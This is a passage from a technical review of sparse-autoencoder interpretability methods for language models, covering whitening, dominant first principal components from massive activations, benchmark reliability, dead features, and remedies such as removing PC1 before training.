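| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1 | 9.95 | 0.01 |

*Isotropy Matters* (2024), which whitens embeddings for code search, uses $\varepsilon$ deliberately to control how strong the whitening is.

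Delisle and Tan set $\varepsilon$ to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance, as in the example. The effect depends on PC1's share of the variance. A direction whose variance is average among those outside PC1 ends up with a variance of 0.55 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.29 in GPT-2, 0.15 in Pythia-1.4B and only 0.003 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Qwen, whitening therefore mostly shrinks PC1 and leaves many of the other directions in their original proportions.

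The covariance must also be estimated from a finite sample. Sarawatula and Klindt used 20,480 tokens for the 768 coordinates of Pythia-160M and 32,768 tokens for the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma-2-2B. Even if the activations were independent across tokens and had no heavy tails, random matrix theory implies that the true variances after whitening would range from about 0.70 to 1.54 in Pythia and from 0.62 to 1.85 in Gemma. Tokens from the same text are related, so the real ranges are probably wider.

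### Many whitening matrices, one metric

A matrix $W$ whitens the data if $W\Sigma W^\top = I$. For any orthogonal $Q$, $QW$ then whitens the data too, so there are infinitely many whitening matrices. The matrix $D^{-1/2}E^\top$ gives PCA whitening, and $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives zero-phase (ZCA) whitening. A third version uses the Cholesky factorization, which writes $\Sigma^{-1}$ as a triangular matrix times its transpose. According to *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015), ZCA is the only version with a symmetric whitening matrix, while PCA whitening does not determine the sign of each coordinate. ZCA also keeps the whitened data as close as possible to the original. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) notes that a person can still recognize an image after ZCA whitening, but not after PCA whitening.

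For an SAE the choice hardly matters, because every version gives the error metric $\Sigma^{-1}$ and the remaining rotation affects only details of training.

Whitening also removes the dependence on units that separates covariance PCA from correlation PCA. Suppose we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix $A$ and then whiten them with $W'$. The product $W'A$ whitens the original activations, so it equals $QW$ for some rotation $Q$. The SAE's training problem is therefore the same, up to a rotation, whatever coordinates the activations came in. A positive $\varepsilon$ breaks this invariance, because the units determine whether a direction's variance is small compared with $\varepsilon$.

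### From images to activations

Whitening has roots in neuroscience. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that the senses recode their input efficiently, and Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich later argued that the retina removes correlations from its input. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so broad patterns of light and dark account for much more of the variance than fine detail does. Before learning a sparse code for natural images in 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied a filter that evened out these variances but suppressed the finest detail, where noise is worst. Their code consisted of small oriented edges like those that neurons in the visual cortex respond to.

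Independent component analysis (ICA) whitens data so that only a rotation is left to find. It assumes that the data mix as many independent sources as there are dimensions, so that $x - \mu = As$, where each source has variance one. After whitening, $(WA)(WA)^\top = I$, so the remaining mixing matrix $WA$ is orthogonal. The sources' departure from a normal distribution determines this rotation, as in Rohe and Zeng's analysis of varimax. With 768 dimensions, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528.

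A dictionary with more directions than dimensions gets only part of this benefit, because its directions cannot all become perpendicular. If the features are uncorrelated and we scale each direction by its feature's standard deviation, whitening minimizes the sum of squared inner products among all the directions, including each direction's product with itself, for a given total squared length. This reduces overlap overall, but individual pairs can still overlap substantially.

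Johnson and Corcoran (2013), in *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders*, cite a related result by Quoc Le and colleagues: sparse autoencoders, sparse coding and ICA minimize the same family of losses, but only if the data are approximately white. A linear autoencoder that encodes with a matrix $U$ and decodes with $U^\top$ shows why. For centered data, its average reconstruction error is

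$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(U^\top U - I)\,\Sigma\,(U^\top U - I)\big].$$

When $\Sigma = I$, the reconstruction error is the sum of the squared entries of $U^\top U - I$, so it only penalizes departures from $U^\top U = I$, the constraint that ICA imposes. When the variances are unequal, it penalizes departures more heavily along high-variance directions than along low-variance ones.

Johnson and Corcoran also cite experiments by Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and Honglak Lee, who found that encoders of this general type, which output zero for part of their input range, worked best on whitened data. But whitening is not always necessary. Johnson and Corcoran trained a two-layer autoencoder on unwhitened images of handwritten digits, and its second layer still learned short pen strokes.

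The case for whitening photographs does not apply directly to language models. The unequal variances in photographs have a known and fairly uninteresting cause, whereas those in a language model reflect not only massive activations but also how strong and how common its features are.

### Results on SAEBench

Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained the SAEs in pairs, one with whitening and one without, on the same data in the same order. They count 40 configurations, but the settings they list give 12 ReLU pairs and 8 TopK pairs, or 40 SAEs in all. They measured reconstruction loss in the original units, so the error metric was the same with and without whitening.

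The scores come from a collection of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled. Two of them concern reconstruction. Explained variance is one minus the FVU. The loss score compares the language model's prediction loss with reconstructions in place of activations, $H^*$, to its normal loss $H_{\text{orig}}$ and its loss $H_0$ when zeros replace the activations:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

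A score of one means that the reconstructions do no harm.

The other three scores concern individual concepts. Sparse probing takes a labelled concept, such as a language or a profession, and finds the feature whose average coefficient differs most between texts with and without that concept. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only this feature. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one that has learned gender along with profession. It then sets the 20 features most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier per class and removes the 20 features most important to one class. The score is high if that class's classifier gets worse and the others do not.

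| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

All the differences for ReLU SAEs are statistically significant, but the changes in SCR and TPP for TopK SAEs are not. Sarawatula and Klindt conclude that researchers should strongly consider whitening when interpretability is the main aim.

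Whitening raised TPP by 372% for ReLU SAEs, but from near zero, and these SAEs still scored lower on SCR and TPP than TopK SAEs without whitening. The significance tests also treat pairs as independent, although all of them come from one layer in each of two models. The tests show that the effect is consistent across dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, but not that it holds across models.

Differences in sparsity may explain part of the ReLU results. Sarawatula and Klindt used the same three values of the penalty $\lambda$ with and without whitening, but they computed the penalty on the whitened scale, so the same $\lambda$ can produce a different number of active features. They do not report that number for the ReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAEBench scores depend strongly on the number of active features, and they recommend comparing SAEs over a range of sparsity levels.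 TPP scores, for example, tended to be higher for SAEs with more than 400 active features. The TopK comparison avoids this problem because it fixes the number at 80 or 160, and only probing improved in that comparison.

### How reliable the scores are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited these tests and recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. For a difference between two single runs to be reliable at the 95% level, it had to be at least 0.035 on one-feature probing, 0.031 on SCR with 10 features removed, 0.086 on SCR with 500 removed, and 0.083 on TPP with 50 removed.

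Random noise in the tests probably doesn't explain the whitening results. The probing gains of 0.054 and 0.055 exceed the threshold even for single runs. The ReLU gains on SCR and TPP, 0.095 and 0.078, are averages over 12 pairs, so they are much less noisy than a single comparison.

A bigger problem is that SCR and TPP may not measure quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with known feature directions and checked whether the SAEs that recovered those directions better also scored higher. For one-feature probing of single features that the SAE had room to learn, the rank correlation between score and recovery was 0.70. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 features removed, but −0.31 with 50 removed and −0.64 with 500. Sarawatula and Klindt removed 20, which is between the 10 that gave a positive correlation and the 50 that gave a negative one. Even with 10 removed, a perfect dictionary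 had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP's correlation was −0.03 with 10 features removed and 0.46 with 100.

Both scores also failed a simpler check. Chanin tracked four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and their SCR and TPP scores with 500 features removed got worse during training. This would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

Sparse probing is therefore the best evidence for whitening, but the way the test selects features may account for some of the gain. It ranks features by the difference between their average coefficients on positive and negative examples, which depends on scale. Suppose one feature averages 200 on positive examples and 180 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 100, and another averages 2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test selects the first, although the second separates the examples far better. Whitening brings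 coefficients closer to a common scale, so it could improve the selection without improving the features. Selecting features by mutual information, a measure of association that does not depend on scale, would test this. Chanin also recommends a variant of sparse probing that covers 113 datasets instead of 5 and was the most reliable test in his audit.

### The two-dimensional simulation

Sarawatula and Klindt explain their results by saying that whitening aligns sparsity with the recovery of the true features and makes training easier. They support this with a simulation in which two heavy-tailed sources mix along two directions in a plane. They computed the average L1 norm of the coefficients for more than a million pairs of candidate directions and measured how closely each pair matched the true directions. After whitening, the pairs with the sparsest coefficients were also the closest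 matches, which was often not the case before.

A calculation by hand reproduces the effect. Let two independent sources follow a Laplace distribution (a symmetric distribution with heavier tails than the normal) with an average size of one, and let their directions have a cosine of 0.8. With the true directions as the dictionary, the average L1 norm is 2. With the principal directions it is

$$1.5\left(\sqrt{0.9} + \sqrt{0.1}\right) = 1.90,$$

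so an L1 penalty prefers the wrong directions. After whitening, the true directions are perpendicular, and the norm for the principal directions is 6% higher than for the true ones instead of 5% lower.

However, the effect depends on the sources being almost always active. If each source is zero on 90% of tokens and follows the same distribution on the rest, the norm for the principal directions is 23% higher than for the true ones even without whitening. In a TopK SAE with 80 active features out of 16,384, the average feature is zero on 99.5% of tokens.

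The simulation also has as many directions as dimensions, which is the case where ICA guarantees that whitening helps, whereas the SAEs in the experiments have 7 to 85 times as many features as dimensions. In the simulation, any two non-parallel candidate directions reconstruct the data exactly, so there is no trade-off between sparsity and error. The simulation evaluates a grid of candidates without training anything, so it cannot show that whitening makes training faster or less sensitive to the starting point.

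The TopK results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The simulation measures sparsity by the L1 norm, but TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty. Yet whitening raised their probing accuracy by 0.055, almost the same as the 0.054 gain for ReLU SAEs. A cause common to both types, such as how the test selects features or how features compete early in training, would better explain the similar gains.

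### Error on and off the first component

Delisle and Tan also trained their TopK SAEs on whitened activations. The table compares the results, averaged over three seeds and measured in the original units, with those of the standard SAEs.

| Model | Total FVU, standard | Total FVU, whitened | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, whitened | Prediction loss, standard | Prediction loss, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
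| GPT-2 | 0.0043 | 0.0049 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 4.114 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 | 0.0095 | 0.221 | 0.218 | 3.196 | 3.202 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0440 | 0.0491 | 0.198 | 0.200 | 3.042 | 3.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.323 | 0.196 | 2.505 | 2.465 |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the content error by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value. The increase came from PC1. The whitened SAE left only about 0.07% of PC1's variance unexplained, but PC1's variance is so large that this made up three quarters of the total error. The extra error on PC1 evidently did little harm, because the language model's predictions improved.

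Whitening raised total error for Qwen, so a researcher using that measure alone would have rejected it. The increase came entirely from tokens with extreme norms. On the remaining tokens, total error fell by 16% and content error by 18%.

Removing PC1 before training gave nearly the same result as whitening in Qwen, reducing content error by 37.6% with the same number of coefficients. This is expected because whitening with this $\varepsilon$ mostly shrinks PC1 in Qwen. So the Qwen result is good evidence for reducing PC1's influence, but weak evidence for equalizing the other directions.

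In the other three models, whitening raised or lowered the content error by less than 2%. PC1 has about 30 times the variance of all other directions combined in GPT-2, compared with about 800 times in Qwen, so it may have distorted GPT-2's standard SAE much less.

Both papers include experiments on Gemma-2-2B, but with different layers, dictionary sizes and training texts. Delisle and Tan also computed the training loss on the whitened scale, while Sarawatula and Klindt computed it in the original units. Neither paper tests whether whitening makes features more reproducible across random seeds, so its effect on the sharing rate is unknown.

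### Dead features in low-rank activations

Whitening helps most clearly where a few directions dominate on nearly every token. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Centering left 73% of features dead at initialization, and about 58% of the features were still dead after training. With whitening, Simon and colleagues found no dead features at initialization.

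In the extreme case where one direction held all the variance, every feature's pre-activation would be the same signal multiplied by a constant specific to that feature. With $k = 64$, the 64 features with the largest positive constants would be active whenever the signal was positive, and the 64 with the most negative constants whenever it was negative. The other 8,064 features in a dictionary of 8,192, or 98.4%, would never be active. In Evo1, a few more directions contribute, so more features are active. Live features have a median pre-activation variance 2.9 times that of dead ones. Some features with moderate variance are also dead, because they peak on the same tokens as stronger features and never outrank them.

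Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduced the share of dead features at initialization only from 73% to 49%, because it leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. Simon and colleagues also replaced each principal component's variance $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i^{1-\alpha}$, so that $\alpha = 0$ means centering only and $\alpha = 1$ means full whitening. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ is Pareto scaling applied to the principal components. Dead features disappeared at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6, so full whitening was not needed to eliminate them. That value reduces a thousandfold difference in variance to a sixteenfold one.

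Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank of the activations is below about 2% of the dimension. The effective rank equals the dimension if all directions have the same variance and one if a single direction has all the variance. In their data, every layer with many dead features after centering was below this threshold, but so were some layers with few. An early layer of the vision model DINOv2-L, with an effective rank of 1.3% of the dimension, had only 2.3% dead features after centering, while a layer of ESM3 at 1.4% had 20.8%. Counting dead features in an untrained SAE after centering is a more direct check and needs only a sample of activations.

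Centering GPT-2's activations, without whitening them, left no dead features at initialization in any layer, even though PC1 holds 97% of the variance. PC1 is this large because of rare tokens with massive activations, so on all other tokens the features have fairly equal chances of activating. Simon and colleagues normalize each token before computing the effective rank, and by that measure GPT-2 is at 46%.

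Another remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts the features in the directions of largest variance and leaves the activations and the loss unchanged. In Evo1, it prevented dead features only when all features started along one line or in one plane, which wastes a large dictionary.

### Weak directions and noise

The main objection to whitening, as to standardizing, is that it amplifies weak directions, which may contain mostly noise. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that their SAEs may have used capacity on noisy directions, which would explain the worse reconstruction. Simon and colleagues also caution that high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth decomposing.

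The amount of dictionary capacity that goes to noise depends on how the training loss is computed. If the loss is computed on the whitened scale, as in Delisle and Tan's experiments, reconstructing a noisy direction reduces the loss as much as reconstructing any other direction. Sarawatula and Klindt compute the loss in the original units, so reconstructing a weak direction barely reduces it. Whitening can still favor noise in their setup, because the L1 penalty and the TopK ranking both depend on the whitened scale.

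Sparse coding offers some protection because noise is not sparse. After whitening, a concept that has its own direction and is present on 1% of tokens has a length of about 10 when it appears, while normally distributed noise in a given direction rarely exceeds 3. A TopK SAE would therefore keep the concept. Superposition weakens this protection. If 80 equally strong, uncorrelated features are active on each token and share all the variance of 768 whitened directions, each has a length of only $\sqrt{768/80} = 3.1$, and a large noise fluctuation can be as large.

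A larger $\varepsilon$ limits how much whitening amplifies weak directions, and a smaller $\alpha$ preserves some of the original differences in variance. A third option is to discard the weakest components. In photographs, the weak directions are the fine details, so these methods resemble Olshausen and Field's filter, and *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* describes $\varepsilon$ as a low-pass filter. Sarawatula and Klindt propose combining whitening with denoising, or training the SAE on the language model's prediction loss instead of the reconstruction error.

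All of these methods except the last assume that low variance means noise. A camera adds random error to each pixel, but a language model computes its activations from the text with no error beyond rounding. A weak direction is noise only if later layers don't use it, which can't be determined from variance alone. Researchers could test this more directly by replacing the values along a group of weak directions with their averages and measuring how much the model's predictions change. They could then choose $\varepsilon$ or $\alpha$ so that the directions that affect predictions keep enough weight. In the whitening experiments so far, $\varepsilon$ was a constant or a fixed fraction of the largest variance, and the only test of $\alpha$ counted dead features.

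## Dominant directions and extreme tokens

Whitening weakens every strong direction, but in many language models most of the imbalance in variance comes from the first principal component (PC1). In November 2026, Delisle and Tan published the most detailed study so far of how PC1 affects a dictionary and what happens when researchers remove PC1 from the activations.

### Why one direction dominates

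Massive activations cause PC1's share of 70% to 99.9% at the middle layers of the ten models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward networks add extreme values to a few coordinates of certain tokens. The values stay in the residual stream until one or more layers near the end add similar values of the opposite sign. The affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed ratios, so the extreme tokens all lie close to one line. In GPT-2, the main coordinates are 447, 378 and 138, with values of around 3,000, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026).

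Whether a token produces massive activations depends more on its position than its meaning. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced them at the start of a text. Full stops and line breaks can produce them elsewhere. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these activations as implicit attention biases because they do not form in models that have explicit bias parameters for the same purpose.

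One long activation is enough to create a dominant direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove this for uncentered activations. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of the others. Projecting all the tokens onto the first token's direction gives a total squared length of

$$M + \sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i \;\ge\; M,$$

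where $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token. The strongest direction must do at least as well, so its share of the total is at least $M/(M+R)$. If a passage has one token of norm 3,000 and 127 tokens of norm 100, that share is at least 88%. In Llama-3-8B, they removed the first feed-forward network's contribution to the first token, and the dominant direction did not form.

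PC1 dominates most in the middle of the network. Delisle and Tan found that in Pythia-160M, PC1's share rises from 5% at the embedding to 93% at layer 3, then falls to 45% at layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it stays at about 4% to 5% throughout.

### Rebuilding one direction from several features

PC1 is a single well-defined direction, but a TopK SAE can represent it in infinitely many ways. Suppose an activation is $x = av$, where $v$ is the unit vector along PC1 and $a$ is positive. A dictionary that contains $v$ needs one coefficient, $a$. Now take any unit vector $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and any angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, and let the dictionary contain the two columns

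$$d_+ = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u.$$

If both have the coefficient $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel:

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-) = av.$$

The reconstruction is exact for every choice of $u$ and $\theta$. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it does not favor any of these choices when $k$ is at least 2. Representing negative values of $a$ requires a second pair of columns pointing in the opposite directions.

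Two training runs can therefore reconstruct the same PC1 from features that do not match. If one run uses $u$ and the other uses a vector perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, every column of the first pair has a cosine similarity of $\cos^2\theta$ with every column of the second pair. At 60° this is 0.25, far below the 0.7 threshold for counting a feature as shared.

The same algebra explains why such features can look very important. A common test of importance sets one feature to zero and measures the damage. Setting one of these features to zero leaves an uncancelled part along $u$.

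| Features set to zero | Squared error | At $\theta = 60°$ | At $\theta = 80°$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two | $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$ | $a^2$ | $8.3\,a^2$ |
| Both | $a^2$ | $a^2$ | $a^2$ |

At 80°, removing one feature causes eight times as much squared error as removing PC1 entirely.

This proof covers only activations that contain nothing but PC1. Real activations have other content, which could favour some of the solutions. Delisle and Tan retrained only the features related to PC1 from 40 random starts across eight models, and none of the new sets came within 1% of the original set's reconstruction error. So the alternatives were not interchangeable, at least in dictionaries whose other features had already adapted to the original set.

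### Importance and reproducibility

To test whether this happens in practice, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, with $k = 64$ and four features per dimension. The training text was five million tokens of Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, in passages of at most 128 tokens. They trained SAEs with five random seeds for most models, but used three seeds in some experiments and two for the largest model. They then ranked each dictionary's features by how much the language model's prediction loss rose when they set the feature to zero.

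The table gives sharing rates for nine of the models and PC1's share of the variance on held-out text. The last two columns show the remedies discussed below.

| Model | PC1's share | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1-aligned features excluded | Top 50, PC1 removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
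| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, the features that matter most to the model are the hardest to find again. Typically, 43 or more of the 50 most important features have no match in another run. In the Gemma models, where PC1 is weakest, the most important features are the easiest to find again, as one would expect.

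The unstable features are the ones that together reconstruct PC1. Delisle and Tan call them tiles. A typical dictionary has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features, and at most 2.6% of them recur in another run. A tile can be almost perpendicular to PC1, because the lower limit on its cosine with PC1 is 0.1 in some models, which is an angle of 84°. A feature that points nearly along PC1 recurs in every run, but half of the dictionaries have no such feature.

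There is also direct evidence of cancellation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the parts of the PC1-related features perpendicular to PC1 have a total squared length 457 times the squared length of their sum. For random sets of features, the ratio is about one. Delisle and Tan also removed only the perpendicular part of each top-50 feature, which leaves PC1 intact. This still did 71% to 107% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

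The ranking also depends on how a researcher removes a feature. Instead of setting the feature to zero, the researcher can replace its nonzero coefficients with nonzero values it takes elsewhere. With this method, the top-50 sharing rate is 83% in GPT-2 even without any remedy, so zeroing causes most of the problem in GPT-2. In Pythia-1.4B, the rate is still only 27.5%.

The failure affects only the top of the ranking. Among the 300 most important features in GPT-2, the sharing rate is 60%, above the rate for the whole dictionary. But researchers usually pick features from the top, for example when they trace how a model computes an answer.

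### The error that total variance hides

A dominant PC1 also distorts the standard reconstruction score. The earlier approximation, that content FVU is about $1/(1-w)$ times total FVU when PC1's share of the variance is $w$, assumes almost no error along PC1. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the squared error lies along PC1, leaving PC1 out multiplies the numerator of FVU by $1-\varepsilon$ and the denominator by $1-w$, so the exact ratio is

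$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-w}.$$

In the standard SAEs $\varepsilon$ is below 0.3%, so the approximation is accurate.

| Model | $w$ | Total FVU | Content FVU | Measured ratio | $1/(1-w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.888% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 | 893 |
| GPT-2 | 96.850% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.575% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

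In Qwen, the PC1 coefficient alone, one number per token, would explain 99.89% of the total variance. The dictionary's 14,336 features raise that only to 99.96%, although they explain two thirds of the variance outside PC1.

The formula fails for SAEs that reconstruct PC1 less accurately. In the whitened SAE for Qwen, three quarters of the error lay along PC1, so the ratio was only about a quarter of $1/(1-w)$. Computing content FVU directly avoids the problem.

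A dictionary with a content FVU of 14% or 33% is still useful. By comparison, 64 principal components beyond PC1 leave 54% of the content variance in GPT-2 unexplained, and choosing the best 64 separately for each token leaves 36%.

### Removing PC1 and restoring it

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, bypass, is to train the SAE on activations with the PC1 component removed, then add that component back to the SAE's output. In the models whose top features were less reproducible than their other features, this raised the top-50 sharing rate from at most 39.5% to at least 73%. In a smaller test on Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the rate from 4% to 86%. Removing up to 49 more components left it between 74% and 90%, so PC1 was the main cause of the low sharing rate.

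Removing an arbitrary direction does not help. Delisle and Tan tested this with crosscoders, dictionaries trained jointly on two sets of activations, such as those of two layers. Removing PC1 from both sets raised sharing among the top 50 from 3–4% to 83–93%. Removing a random direction instead left it at or below 3.3%.

Adding PC1 back is essential because the language model relies on it. Replacing the PC1 coefficient with its overall average raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.93 to 4.73 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. Replacing it with its average at the same position in the passage left GPT-2's loss at 3.93, so in that model PC1 reflects little except position. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44 because its PC1 also depends on the text.

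**Reconstruction.** Removing PC1 lowered content FVU by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Replacing activations with their reconstructions increases prediction loss, and removing PC1 reduced that increase by 44% in Qwen and 8% in GPT-2. Because the method stores one extra number per token, Delisle and Tan also tested it with only 63 active features. Qwen kept 99% of the improvement in content FVU, and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

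Some of the improvement comes from features that no longer have to represent PC1. On tokens with large norms, about 63 of the 64 active features in the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the number was 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen.

The figure for Qwen may be a side effect of centering. Delisle and Tan's data imply that the 1.9% of tokens with large norms lie about 15,000 units from the other tokens along PC1. These tokens shift the mean toward them by 1.9% of that distance, so after centering, each ordinary token lies about 280 units from the origin along PC1, while the rest of its activation has a typical length of only about 65. A decoder bias could cancel this offset. But most of PC1 lies in a few coordinates, and at their learning rate each entry of the bias can move by only about 6 during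 training, so the features would have to represent the constant offset.

If this explanation is right, centering on the geometric median should give Qwen much of the same benefit without removing PC1. The study does not include that comparison.

Without retraining an existing dictionary, a researcher can drop from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the first principal component (PC1) is at least 0.01. This excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of live features and gave sharing rates of 77.5% to 96%, about the same as retraining. Reproducibility therefore improves mainly because different features are ranked, and the main reason to retrain is better reconstruction.

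The newly selected features are also more useful for changing the behaviour of GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. Delisle and Tan edited five features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. In these three models, the edits never succeeded with features from the original top 50. Excluding the PC1-aligned features raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively, and retraining without PC1 raised them to 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%. In Gemma-2-2B, every method succeeded 64% to 65% of the time.

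### Adding an L1 penalty

The two-column example also suggests a change to the loss, because an L1 penalty favours a column along PC1. The two coefficients add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is $2a$ at 60° and approaches $a$ only as both columns approach PC1. By the triangle inequality, nonnegative coefficients on unit columns cannot add up to less than $a$.

Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty, $\beta\lVert z\rVert_1$, to the TopK loss for GPT-2. With $\beta = 0.3$, the top-50 sharing rate rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and content FVU hardly changed. ReLU SAEs, whose loss already includes an L1 penalty, had top-50 sharing rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models tested.

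However, the penalty did not produce the single aligned feature of the simple example. The number of features with a squared cosine between 0.01 and 0.3 to PC1 rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But 72% of them now recurred in other runs, up from 3%, so the way PC1 was divided among features became more consistent across runs.

The right value of $\beta$ also depends on the training set-up. In Pythia-1.4B, $\beta = 0.1$ raised sharing from 10% to 94%, while $\beta = 10$ left only 8 active features per token and a content FVU of 0.54. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that also limited the size of the gradients, $\beta = 0.3$ left almost no features active.

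### Leaving out extreme tokens

Since a few tokens cause the problem, researchers can also leave them out. The simplest way is to drop the first position of every passage. Delisle and Tan computed PC1's share of the variance with and without that position.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with a start marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
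| Llama-3.1-8B, without a start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position works in GPT-2 but fails in Qwen, where massive activations also occur at later positions. In Llama, it depends on whether the text begins with the special start-of-text token. Nearly all the extreme variance is at the first position when that token is present, but dropping the first position leaves most of the variance in place when it is absent. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding all special tokens lowers PC1's share of the variance from 76.5% to 14.9%.

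Researchers can exclude tokens when they train the dictionary, when they rank its features, or when they measure its error. For GPT-2, excluding the first position only from the ranking, without retraining, raised the top-50 sharing rate from 5.5% to 70%.

Excluding tokens from training is riskier. Delisle and Tan excluded activations whose centered norm exceeded ten times the median when training SAEs, then tested the SAEs on data with and without the extreme tokens.

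| Model | Total FVU on all tokens, standard | Total FVU on all tokens, filtered training | Content FVU on ordinary tokens, standard | Content FVU on ordinary tokens, filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0043 | 3.53 | 0.136 | 0.134 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 | 0.080 | 0.229 | 0.228 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044 | 6.44 | 0.198 | 0.195 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.315 | 0.278 | 0.343 |

When evaluated on all tokens, the filtered SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma had an FVU above one, which is worse than returning the mean. GPT-2's prediction loss with reconstructed activations rose from 4.11 to 5.32. On ordinary tokens, filtering reduced the error by less than 2% in three models and increased it in Qwen. Anyone who uses such a dictionary has to apply the same filter and leave the excluded tokens' activations unchanged.

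Another option is to train a separate dictionary on the extreme tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) does this for the vision model DINOv2, which produces activations with very large norms for some background patches of an image. It trains one SAE on the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms and another on the rest, each with its own global scaling factor. The extreme tokens can then be studied separately, but the features of the two dictionaries are not directly comparable in scale.

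Excluding tokens from evaluation changes the reported error, even when the reason for excluding them is unrelated to PC1. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured SAE errors only after position 200 in passages of 1,024 tokens, because SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily. Their figures therefore describe the later part of a long text and should not be compared with an average over short passages.

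### Short passages and small gains elsewhere

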